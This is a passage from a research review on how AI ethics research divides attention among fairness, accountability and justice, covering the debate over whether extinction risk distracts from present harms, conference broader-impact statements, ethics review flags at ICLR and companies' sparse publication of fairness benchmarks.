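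### The argument that extinction is a distraction

Critics of AI safety mostly worry about politics, money and news coverage, and conference papers are a poor measure of these. In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Critics such as Timnit Gebru and the editors of *Nature* replied that talk of a future catastrophe distracts from the harm AI already does. Some supporters of AI safety do rank future risks above present harms. Silva and Oduro cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who said the possibility that machines will replace humans as the dominant intelligence is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination.

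Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the argument out in steps. Talk of extinction supposedly has four effects:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. It lets technology executives dominate discussions of policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It lets AI companies turn public debate towards future risks.
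4. It leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

If it does all this, the argument concludes, it distracts from the harm AI causes today.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt most of these steps. They think ChatGPT's success explains the investment more simply. Executives have also dominated policy in the tobacco and energy industries, where they usually played risks down. It would be risky for a company that wanted to avoid regulation to tell politicians that its product might kill everyone. Most importantly, total attention to AI's dangers can grow, because someone who worries about one danger may start to notice others. They accept that there could be some trade-offs. For example, removing prejudice from training data may do little to prevent a catastrophe. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so not all of them are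 neutral.

Later events have weakened some of their political evidence. They pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI, which addressed bias and fraud, and to a bill on catastrophic risk that Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed in 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and that September Newsom signed a law on the most advanced models. Silva and Oduro cite this law, and a similar one in New York, as signs that policy has moved from present harms towards catastrophic ones. Trump's decision is weak evidence for the distraction argument, though, since his administration also opposed research on equity for its own political reasons.

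Silva and Oduro make a stronger case from AI companies' safety frameworks, which commit a company to act if a model becomes too dangerous. Most cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but set no limit for discrimination. NVIDIA's framework is an exception, because large-scale discrimination triggers a mandatory review by an ethics committee. Most companies therefore leave fairness out of some of their most important commitments, but they might have done so even if nobody had worried about extinction.

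### Testing the argument on the public

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three experiments on how the public reacts to news about AI. Most of the 10,800 participants were in the United States and the rest were in Britain. Some read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

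Participants then rated various outcomes of AI. In the first experiment, reading about extinction raised their belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. It also raised their belief that AI could cause immediate harm by 0.18 points, the opposite of the effect distraction would have. The second effect was weaker in the third experiment and no longer significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

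One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed significance after the same correction, and the effect did not appear in the third and largest experiment. In all groups, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

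This is good evidence that a few alarming articles don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. But the participants could rate every problem as serious, whereas a foundation can't spend the same money on two projects. They also read the news items only once, so the experiments can't show how years of coverage might affect people's views. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

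The risk of extinction from AI may not hold the public's attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns about it have failed to mobilise people for long. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found more support for an approach based on problems closer to everyday life, such as jobs, relationships and mental health.

There is much less evidence about funders. Swoboda and colleagues note that organisations working on AI ethics kept receiving money after the alarm of 2023, but that was before the American government cancelled grants in 2025. If research on fairness declines over the next few years, it will be hard to separate the effect of those cuts from the effect of competition from safety research.

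### Why the counts can't settle the cause

Paper counts alone cannot show whether safety research has drawn people away from fairness research. Suppose 100 people work on fairness and 20 on safety, each writing one paper a year, and five years later the numbers are 100 and 70. The counts would be the same whether 50 fairness researchers switched to safety and 50 new students replaced them, or nobody switched and the 50 new safety researchers came from image recognition.

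The counts also can't show how much research on ethics there would have been without the growth of safety. Ethics kept its share of papers, but that share might have been expected to rise after 2022 simply because ChatGPT brought AI into many more people's lives. Safety may have drawn some of the students and money that would otherwise have gone to ethics. But it may also have brought in people who would never have worked on ethics, and made reviewers more willing to accept papers about any kind of harm.

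Even a clear fall in ethics papers just as safety papers rose wouldn't prove that one caused the other, because a new technology or a change in government funding could affect both. The researchers in Roytburg and Miller's network who published on both subjects might include many who left ethics for safety, but the network doesn't show which subject each person worked on first.

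## How is the attention divided among fairness, accountability and justice?

Fairness receives far more study than accountability or justice, at least at AI conferences. It was the main subject of 42% of ethics papers at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. Accountability was the main subject of between 5% and 13%, depending on which topics one counts under it. Justice is harder to count because the main surveys have no category for it. The balance varies a lot between conferences.

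### Topics at ten conferences

Silva and Oduro also gave each of their 4,226 ethics papers one of 20 main topics, which they arranged in seven groups.

| Group | Papers | Share | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and discrimination | 1,778 | 42.1% | Who gets goods such as loans (883), stereotypes and social bias (690), systems that work worse for some groups (205) |
| Privacy and surveillance | 976 | 23.1% | Privacy (949), surveillance and policing (27) |
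| Information, society and values | 723 | 17.1% | Philosophical foundations (313), copyright and consent (190), misinformation (187), environmental and societal impact (33) |
| Accountability and transparency | 194 | 4.6% | Documentation (93), ways to contest a decision (70), explanations for the people affected (31) |
| Participation and power | 194 | 4.6% | Design with communities (94), labour and data work (58), Global South and decolonial perspectives (42) |
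| Governance and law | 183 | 4.3% | Regulation and standards (140), public-sector AI (25), anti-discrimination and rights law (18) |
| Auditing | 178 | 4.2% | Methods, tools and access (111), audits of algorithms (67) |

Accountability's share is small partly because of how Silva and Oduro defined the groups. They put auditing in its own group, although it is one of the main tools of accountability research. They also separate regulation from accountability, although regulation often determines who must answer to whom.

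| What counts as accountability | Papers | Share | Fairness papers for each one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability and transparency only | 194 | 4.6% | 9.2 |
| Auditing as well | 372 | 8.8% | 4.8 |
| Governance and law as well | 555 | 13.1% | 3.2 |

Fairness is well ahead even on the widest definition.

No group is called justice. The closest is participation and power, with 4.6% of the papers. Adding the papers on surveillance and policing and on environmental and societal impact brings the share to 6%. Adding philosophical foundations brings it to 13%, but many of those papers probably deal with other moral questions. The fairness group may also include some research on justice. For example, a paper on why nobody in a district can get a loan might be counted there as a paper on who gets loans.

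Overall, fairness has stayed near 40% of ethics papers and privacy near 22%, but individual conferences differ. At NeurIPS and ICML, almost half of the ethics papers concern privacy. FAccT and AIES spread their papers across governance, participation and accountability, topics that rarely appear at the machine-learning conferences.

### Where research on race appears

Silva and Oduro also identified 254 papers that treat race as a central or substantial topic.

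| Conferences | Share of all papers | Papers focused on race |
|---|---|---|
| FAccT, AIES and EAAMO | 2.5% | 139 (55%) |
| Language processing | 21.1% | 85 (33%) |
| Machine learning | 76.5% | 30 (12%) |

The gap between 2.5% and 55% is so large partly because the three specialist conferences publish little except ethics. It is fairer to compare the 55% with these conferences' share of all ethics papers, which is about 34%. Researchers on race do depend on these conferences more than other ethics researchers do, but by much less than a factor of 22.

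The number of ethics papers focused on race grew from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, but their share of ethics research stayed between 5% and 7%. Of the 254 papers, 137 refer only to racial or ethnic minorities in general. Just 77 papers in the whole collection name Black or African-diaspora communities. The true number is somewhat higher, because the language model read only abstracts and missed phrases such as "dark-skinned patients".

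About 21% of those 77 papers draw on evidence from study participants, compared with 10% of all ethics papers, and 19% draw on evidence from systems already in use, compared with 5%. Both kinds of evidence take longer to collect than a score on a public dataset.

### FAccT's first four years

Accountability receives more attention at FAccT. Laufer and colleagues collected 224 papers, including 38 extended abstracts, from its first four meetings (2018 to 2021). Two members of the team labelled each paper's topics, methods, discipline and data. They started with the three subjects in the conference's name and took subtopics from its calls for papers. After testing the scheme on a fifth of the papers, they added a fourth topic, long-term impact.

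| Topic | Share of papers | Most common subtopic |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 69% | Discrimination between groups |
| Transparency | 26% | Explaining a model's decisions |
| Accountability | 26% | Professional codes and industry standards |
| Long-term impact | 17% | Trust and disinformation |

Fairness leads accountability by less than three to one in Laufer and colleagues' count, compared with nine to one on Silva and Oduro's narrowest definition. One reason is that Laufer and colleagues let a paper have several topics. Suppose that, of 100 papers, 50 are about fairness only, 10 about accountability only, 20 about both and 20 about neither. Counting every topic gives 70 for fairness and 30 for accountability, a ratio of 2.3 to one. If each paper can have only one topic, and 15 of the 20 papers about both are assigned to fairness, the counts are 65 and 15, a ratio of 4.3 to one.

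Research on fairness and accountability was also narrower than those names suggest. Most fairness papers dealt with unequal outcomes between groups, and few covered procedure, such as whether people could correct mistakes in their records. Most accountability papers dealt with self-governance, in which developers adopt standards or audit their own systems. Laufer and colleagues found very little on regulation or enforcement. In Bovens's terms, researchers had studied the account developers give of their conduct but neglected the forum that judges it and the consequences that may follow.

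Justice wasn't one of the topics. The closest to it was a subtopic of accountability covering approaches that start from the perspectives of historically marginalised people.

As a check, Laufer and colleagues ran a program that finds words that often occur together. It sorted the text of the 186 full papers into 22 themes, four of them about fairness. Accountability was a smaller theme but became more prominent every year, and legal and social-science papers also increased.

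The 60 people who answered the questionnaire also rated five areas of research. They rated algorithm development fairly high for intellectual merit, but placed it behind three other areas for its effect on society and as a future priority. When asked which values FAccT should add, some wanted more work on structural justice, including the role of power and capitalism. Several criticised narrow technical definitions of fairness, and some warned that companies could use them to excuse existing practices.

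Others had the opposite complaint. One had heard people speak of engineers with "true disdain", and another asked whether the community wanted to do things or complain about them. The replies are too few to show which view is more common, but they show that people at FAccT disagreed about whether the field needed more technical work on fairness.

### FAccT in 2026

Authors who submit to FAccT choose one or more of six focus areas. The 325 papers that FAccT accepted in 2026 had these as their primary areas:

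| Primary focus | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and evaluation practices | 115 | 35% |
| Experiences and interactions | 78 | 24% |
| Power and practice | 40 | 12% |
| System development and deployment | 32 | 10% |
| Law and policy | 30 | 9% |
| Normative foundations | 30 | 9% |

These areas mostly describe how researchers work, not which value they study. FAccT's 2026 call for papers put assessments of fairness, justice, safety, privacy and accountability under evaluations. An audit of a bank's approvals and a test of a chatbot's safety could both be classed as evaluations, so the 115 papers don't show that fairness still dominates.

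The area closest to justice is power and practice, which covers research on power relations that draws on fields such as history and sociology. It had more papers than system development, which would be unlikely at NeurIPS. Its 12% share is also well above the 4.6% for participation and power across all ten conferences, even though FAccT counts participatory design under a different area, experiences and interactions.

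The 2026 figure for evaluation is lower than the previous year's, but the two aren't directly comparable. According to ACM FAccT, more than half of the previous year's submissions chose evaluation, but that figure counted every area an author selected, while the 2026 figure counts only the primary area of accepted papers.

### Naming the people affected

A paper can be about fairness without discussing anyone in particular. Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022), in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, analysed 526 papers from the first four years of FAccT and AIES. They read the abstract, introduction and conclusion or discussion of each one and asked three questions:

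- **Is it concrete?** A concrete paper deals with an existing technology, particular people or a specific social setting. An abstract one relies on universal principles, thought experiments or mainly mathematical definitions.
- **How far does it deal with unequal harm?** The answers were strong, medium, weak, agnostic (no mention of effects on people) and inadequate, meaning naive or even opposed to equity.
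- **Does it name the groups affected?** They asked this only of the strong, medium and weak papers.

Two people independently judged 91% of the papers, and their agreement was very high, with a kappa above 0.9 on every question.

About 52% of the papers were concrete. On the second question, 40% were agnostic, 31% weak and 17% medium, which leaves about 12% for strong and inadequate together. Naming a group was much more common in papers that took unequal harm seriously:

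| Treatment of unequal harm | Papers that name a group |
|---|---|
| Weak | 38% |
| Medium | 76% |
| Strong | 89% |

Multiplying these rates by the size of each category gives about 12%, 13% and at most 11% of all the papers, so no more than about 36% named a group that AI systems harm. Race and gender were by far the most common kinds of group.

Half of the AIES papers were agnostic, compared with a quarter at FAccT. Both conferences were changing, and the combined share of strong and medium papers rose from 12% in 2018 to 37% in 2021.

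The high agreement shows that the readers applied the scheme consistently, but the scheme is built on a view of good research. A proof that two fairness criteria conflict could count as abstract, even if it helps people understand a real court's risk scores. An AIES paper on controlling advanced AI may also have no particular group to name.

The "inadequate" label depends even more on judgment. One paper that received it described a model, built with the Los Angeles city attorney's office, that predicted who was likely to be arrested again so that the city could prepare social services for them. Birhane and colleagues thought the paper barely considered how race and class shape people's dealings with the police. But Green suggests identifying people who need support as a good use of algorithms in criminal justice, so another reader might have judged the project less harshly.

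Their closer look at papers that cite ProPublica's COMPAS story is more persuasive. Many of these papers mentioned the story or used its data only to show that a new method made predictions fairer. They didn't address where the arrest records came from or whether better predictions would help the people the court was scoring.

### Why fairness leads

Fairness research has shared criteria and public data, such as the COMPAS records, so its results are easy to produce and compare. Finding out why one neighbourhood has more arrests than another may take years, and there is no standard score for comparing the answers.

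This ease of measurement also affects which parts of fairness people study. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026) finds that fairness metrics concern how results are distributed and don't necessarily address the causes of discrimination. *Designing Fair AI for Managing Employees in Organizations* (2020) reviewed 25 papers on designing fair AI and found that 18 dealt with the distribution of outcomes, with a lack of work on punishing wrongdoing or repairing harm. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) similarly argues that researchers tend to reduce race to a single variable with a handful of values, which makes the groups look interchangeable although each has its own history of oppression.

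*Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025), a position paper at ICML, argues that researchers should also measure the social conditions that hold people back. It shows in theory that correcting only for attributes such as race and sex can introduce further structural injustice. Researchers can therefore study at least some questions of justice quantitatively, but they don't yet have the shared datasets and criteria that made fairness research easy to join.

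Ease of measurement explains less about how much attention accountability receives. The cryptographic proofs of Kroll and colleagues are as mathematical as any fairness criterion but never became nearly as popular. Limited access to institutions is a more likely obstacle. Researchers can test a fairness method on public records, but they usually need a bank or its regulator to cooperate to learn whether an audit changed the bank's decisions.

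Employers may also influence which topics researchers study. One person told Laufer and colleagues that "some questions are not asked or are difficult to ask within industrial research". Companies have reason to prefer research on voluntary standards to research on penalties. This would fit the dominance of self-governance, but one anonymous comment is weak evidence of employers' influence.

### Books and journals

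Silva and Oduro counted only the main tracks of conferences and left out journals, books and workshops. Their total therefore does not include the books by Noble, Eubanks and Benjamin, however many people those books influenced.

A count of conference papers can miss much of the research on data justice. According to the *Advancing data justice research and practice interim report* (2025), the first wave of this research came from groups at Cardiff and Tilburg universities that wanted to study exploitation and inequality directly rather than discuss privacy and algorithmic fairness in the abstract. Much of this work appears in journals on policy and communication. *Data justice* (2022), an essay on the different traditions behind the term, appeared in *Internet Policy Review*. Dencik (2025), in *‘Rescuing’ data justice?*, discussed collective responses to the spread of data collection in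 *Information, Communication & Society*. A conference count can also miss research on accountability, since both Citron and Kroll and colleagues published in law reviews.

Silva and Oduro also excluded papers presented at FAccT but published only as abstracts. That made little difference, since only 11 of the 218 papers FAccT accepted in 2025 were of this kind. Most of the missing research is by people who never submit to these conferences.

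Participation and power had 1,584 fewer papers than fairness over the six years, or 264 a year. Journals in law, sociology and communication could plausibly publish enough papers on justice to close that gap. But journals also publish research on fairness, including Hellman's defence of comparing error rates and the hospital study by Obermeyer and colleagues, so counting journal papers would raise both totals.

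## Do AI papers on other subjects take these values into account?

Before 2020, the most influential machine-learning papers hardly ever discussed whom their methods might harm. Large conferences have since told authors to consider the question. Most have responded by writing something about it, but there is much less evidence that they have changed their research.

Counting papers about fairness doesn't show whether papers on other subjects consider it. The bank that refused Jamila probably built its model with methods from those other papers, on subjects such as training models faster or filling gaps in data. If the papers report only a method's average accuracy, the bank may adopt the method without learning that it works worse for women.

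### The most cited papers

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and labelled more than 3,500 sentences with the qualities presented as desirable. Praise for faster training, for example, counted towards efficiency. The team started with a list of seven ethical principles and user rights, so that they would notice these if they appeared, and added other values as they found them, ending with 59 in total.

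| Value | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalisation to new data or tasks | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |
| Justice, autonomy or respect for persons | 0% |

Other values from ethical guidelines were also very rare. Only 15% of the papers explained, even loosely, how the work would meet a need in society, and 68% mentioned no such need. Two papers mentioned possible harm, and only one of them discussed it. The papers that didn't mention harm included some on face-swapping and on identifying people in images.

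The usual way of measuring performance can also hide unfairness. According to Birhane and colleagues, the papers consistently averaged correctness over individual predictions and gave each one equal weight. Suppose researchers test two methods on 900 men and 100 women:

| | Correct for men | Correct for women | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 855 (95%) | 60 (60%) | 915 (91.5%) |
| Method B | 828 (92%) | 80 (80%) | 908 (90.8%) |

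A paper that reports only the last column will present method A as better, although it is wrong twice as often for women. Fairness researchers have studied alternatives to this kind of average, but none of the 100 papers discussed them.

The labels involved some judgment. Pairs of readers agreed 87% of the time on individual sentences, but only moderately (a kappa of 0.45) on which values a whole paper contained. This disagreement makes little difference for a value that appears in nearly every paper or in none.

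The choice of papers matters more, because the team deliberately selected papers that shape the field instead of taking a random sample. The 2008 and 2009 papers also come from a time when hardly anyone in machine learning worked on fairness. If half of the 100 papers are from 2018 and 2019, and 3% of all papers in those years mentioned justice, a random 50 from those years would include none that did about 22% of the time (0.97⁵⁰). The result is therefore good evidence that influential papers didn't use ethical values to persuade readers, but weak evidence about how many papers mentioned those values at all.

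### A newer and much larger count

*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) seems to be the closest thing to a newer replication. The researchers labelled 1,032 sentences by hand, used them to build word lists for ten values, and ran the lists on 226,600 abstracts from 86 computer-science venues from 2013 to 2022.

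Authors in AI wrote increasingly about seven of the ten values over that decade. The increase could include a growing concern for fairness, but it could equally mean that authors had learned to advertise their work better. Jiang and colleagues give no separate figure for fairness, which they grouped with bias, privacy and ethics in a single category. Authors are also unlikely to use an abstract to discuss the harm their work might do.

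Birhane and colleagues had trained programs on their own labels, and they warned against trusting the results. For most values, the programs had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of about 0.5 or less. Jiang and colleagues' word lists scored higher, between 0.71 and 0.88, perhaps partly because ten broad categories are easier to tell apart than dozens of narrow ones. Birhane and colleagues' programs did best on values that authors express in a few standard words, such as accuracy. People can raise a worry about fairness in many ways, so a program could easily miss it.

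### When every author had to answer

In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society, good and bad. This followed a 2018 proposal by Brent Hecht and other computer scientists that peer review should consider a paper's negative effects.

The conference's instructions for broader impact statements were confusing. As Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) point out in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, the conference promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement, but warned that it might reject papers on ethical grounds. Researchers with theoretical papers could write that they foresaw no consequences for society.

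Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers for *AI Ethics Statements*. The statements averaged 169 words, about one paragraph. The longest, at 4,337 words, came with OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, an early large language model, while some consisted only of the words "Not applicable". About 10% of authors opted out in this or a similar way. The rate was 25% for theory papers and 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning.

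Nanayakkara and colleagues read a random 300 of the statements and sorted the effects that authors described:

| Subject | Share of statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias or fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| Generalisability | 15% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Jobs and work | 6% |
| Wider access to technology | 6% |

Given the sample size, the true share for bias or fairness was probably between 19% and 29%. Only 4% of the year's papers were mainly about the social aspects of machine learning, so most of the papers that mentioned bias must have been mainly about something else. This is good evidence that the concern had spread well beyond specialists.

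Many of these mentions lacked detail, though. A paper on cleaning up noisy images warned that failures could lead to "biases" in other systems, but left it unclear whether this meant technical errors or discrimination. Only 6% of the statements recommended anything to make outcomes fairer. On accountability, just 24% indicated who should act to prevent harm. Justice in the wider sense was not among the themes. The closest theme was wider access, which meant letting more people use a technology rather than giving them a say in it.

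Authors also wrote more about benefits than harms. Ashurst and colleagues counted words with meanings close to "positive" and "negative", and found an average of 4.6 positive and 3.6 negative words per statement. They call this a crude measure, and it probably understates the imbalance, because an author who mentions a use in healthcare usually means it as a benefit without calling it one. Most of the 50 researchers surveyed by Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault spent less than two hours on their statement, and almost half spent less than one.

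In 2020, when NeurIPS required a statement about the effects of the research, 90% of authors wrote one, whereas 98% of influential earlier papers never mentioned harm. Most of the difference must come from the requirement, since researchers' views can't have changed that much in a year. Many of the statements didn't mention harm either. Still, the comparison suggests that earlier authors could often have said something about the effects of their work if anyone had asked.

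### From statements to checklists

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after one year. The organisers of the 2021 conference said that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility, and they replaced the statement with a checklist. One of its questions was whether the authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society. This discussion could appear anywhere in the paper, but it now counted towards the page limit. The conference allowed an extra page for this and other new requirements, but authors could use that page for another experiment instead.

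*Deep Value Benchmark*, a paper about whether AI models learn people's underlying values, reproduces a 2025 version of the checklist. The checklist covers both positive and negative effects on society, and its examples include technologies whose decisions could unfairly affect particular groups. Authors may answer that their work has no such effects, but they should explain why.

Answers on the checklist can be very short. *ARA* (2026), a paper on using AI to check whether other research is reproducible, answers the question about the conference's code of ethics in one sentence, which says its authors reviewed and followed the code. Its answer on broader impact is two sentences long and mostly points to the paper's discussion of what automation might do to peer review. A short answer can refer to a serious discussion elsewhere in the paper, or it can reflect almost all the thought the authors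 gave to the matter, and readers can't tell which from the checklist alone.

This makes the checklist harder to study than the 2020 statements. Ashurst and colleagues could extract a clearly labelled section from every paper, but anyone repeating their work now would have to search whole papers for remarks about society.

### What happens after an ethics flag

Conferences also began to ask reviewers to look for ethical problems. At NeurIPS in 2020, reviewers could flag a paper for a team of ethics experts. The following year, the conference accepted several papers on condition that the authors dealt with such problems, and rejected one on ethical grounds.

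*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether these flags change the research. The study uses ICLR because the conference publishes all its submissions and reviews, even for rejected papers.

1. They collected 47,893 submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026, and found 2,498 submissions that at least one reviewer had flagged.
2. They kept the 1,857 that ICLR had rejected or the authors had withdrawn.
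3. They searched for later public versions of these papers, read the 601 most likely matches and confirmed 446.
4. They compared the two versions of each paper, and checked whether the authors had changed the part of the work that the reviewer had objected to.

| Change after the flag | Papers |
|---|---|
| None visible | 217 |
| Mainly wording | 153 |
| Procedures and methods | 57 |
| Mainly procedures | 14 |
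| Mainly methods | 5 |

Only the last three rows (76 papers, or 17%) involve a change to the research, such as removing details that could identify people or adding a safety test. Adding only a paragraph about limitations would count as wording.

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review history of 25 papers. They found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them from the next version. This makes strategic sense because usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, and the next conference would probably choose different reviewers, who might not notice it. Of the three authors who agreed to an interview, one had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results almost unchanged, and compared peer review to a "coin flip".

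These results describe resubmitted papers well, but they are a poor estimate of the overall effect of flags. The study leaves out the 641 flagged papers that ICLR accepted, although authors have the most reason to satisfy a reviewer when acceptance is within reach. It also leaves out projects that were abandoned because of a flag. If this happened to one in ten of the 1,411 rejected or withdrawn papers with no confirmed later version, counting those 141 projects as changed would raise the share that changed from 17% to 37% (217 of 587). The number of abandoned projects could be much lower, since 1,100 of the 2,498 flags date from 2026 and many of those papers may not have reappeared yet.

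Some flags don't call for any change, and in six of the 25 histories the authors already followed the relevant practice. There is also no comparison with how authors respond to technical criticism. If they ignore most reviewer comments after a rejection, they are treating ethical concerns the same way as other criticism.

Nishi and colleagues suggest that authors who resubmit a paper should have to confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags, which an independent ethics reviewer would then assess. They also want a first ethics review before the full paper, because authors have usually collected their data and run most of their experiments by the time they submit it. An objection to how a dataset treats women, for example, is much more useful before the dataset is built.

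### When a rule raises the count

Rules like these make word counts a less reliable measure of concern. For example, in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) searched papers from the four leading computer security and privacy conferences for terms related to ethics. Such terms were largely absent until the late 2000s, but by 2024 they appeared in 22.3% of papers, ranging from 16.5% at the ACM's conference (CCS) to 28.3% at USENIX Security.

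They stopped at 2024 because USENIX Security began requiring an ethics section in 2025. Until then, authors wrote about ethics because they wanted to or because a reviewer asked. In the first round under the new rule, the conference turned away more than 20% of submissions, mainly because they lacked the section.

Including 2025 could have raised the average rate even if researchers had become no more concerned about ethics. If the four conferences publish equally many papers, their 2024 rates average about 22%. Raising USENIX Security's rate to 100% and leaving the others unchanged would lift that average to 40%. Someone who didn't know about the rule might mistake the increase for a dramatic change in the field.

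Growing concern may not fully explain the earlier rise either. Hantke and colleagues note that it could partly reflect more research on how people use security software, a subfield in which authors are more used to discussing ethics. Most of this discussion is about how researchers conduct their studies, such as whether they may use leaked passwords, so the figures can't be compared directly with those on fairness.

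A compulsory ethics section may still change researchers' habits. Hantke and colleagues interviewed 20 security researchers. Some thought that writing such a section makes authors think about ethics, while others feared that authors would merely comply, for example by having a language model write it. A keyword search would not distinguish thoughtful sections from those written only to comply.

### What companies publish

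Companies can release a model without a conference's approval, so these rules cover only the work they submit as papers. In *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024), Nur Ahmed and colleagues found that most AI companies did little or no research on responsible AI, including some that published a great deal on other AI subjects. Company patents also rarely cited such research. Companies can check their products for bias without publishing a paper about it, so these findings are better evidence of how much companies contribute to research than of how carefully they behave.

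Surveys of businesses show more mixed results. A McKinsey survey in Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2021 Report* found that companies paid comparatively little attention to fairness. The 2026 edition reports that the share of businesses with no policy on responsible AI fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. However, having a policy is a minimal step, and these are mostly companies that use AI, not the few that build the most advanced models.

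Almost all of those few developers publish their models' scores on tests of ability, such as SWE-bench, which measures how well a model fixes software, but they seldom publish scores on tests of responsible AI. According to AI News, most entries in the AI Index's table of responsible AI benchmarks are empty, and most leading models have no published result on fairness. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with results on more than two of the benchmarks.

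An empty entry doesn't prove that a developer did no testing. The AI Index notes that companies test their models internally but rarely publish the results in a common form. Still, a bank that wants to use one of these models to help assess loan applications can easily find out which one writes the best code, but it can't compare how they treat applicants of different races unless it runs its own tests.

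This may be partly because there is no agreed fairness test. Stanford HAI says the standardised data needed to track fairness over time doesn't exist. Companies also have a commercial reason to publish a high coding score, whereas a fairness score might attract criticism even if it is better than a rival's.

The table is already out of date as a guide to individual models. Developers have since replaced Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the models named in AI News, and their reports on newer models may include different tests.
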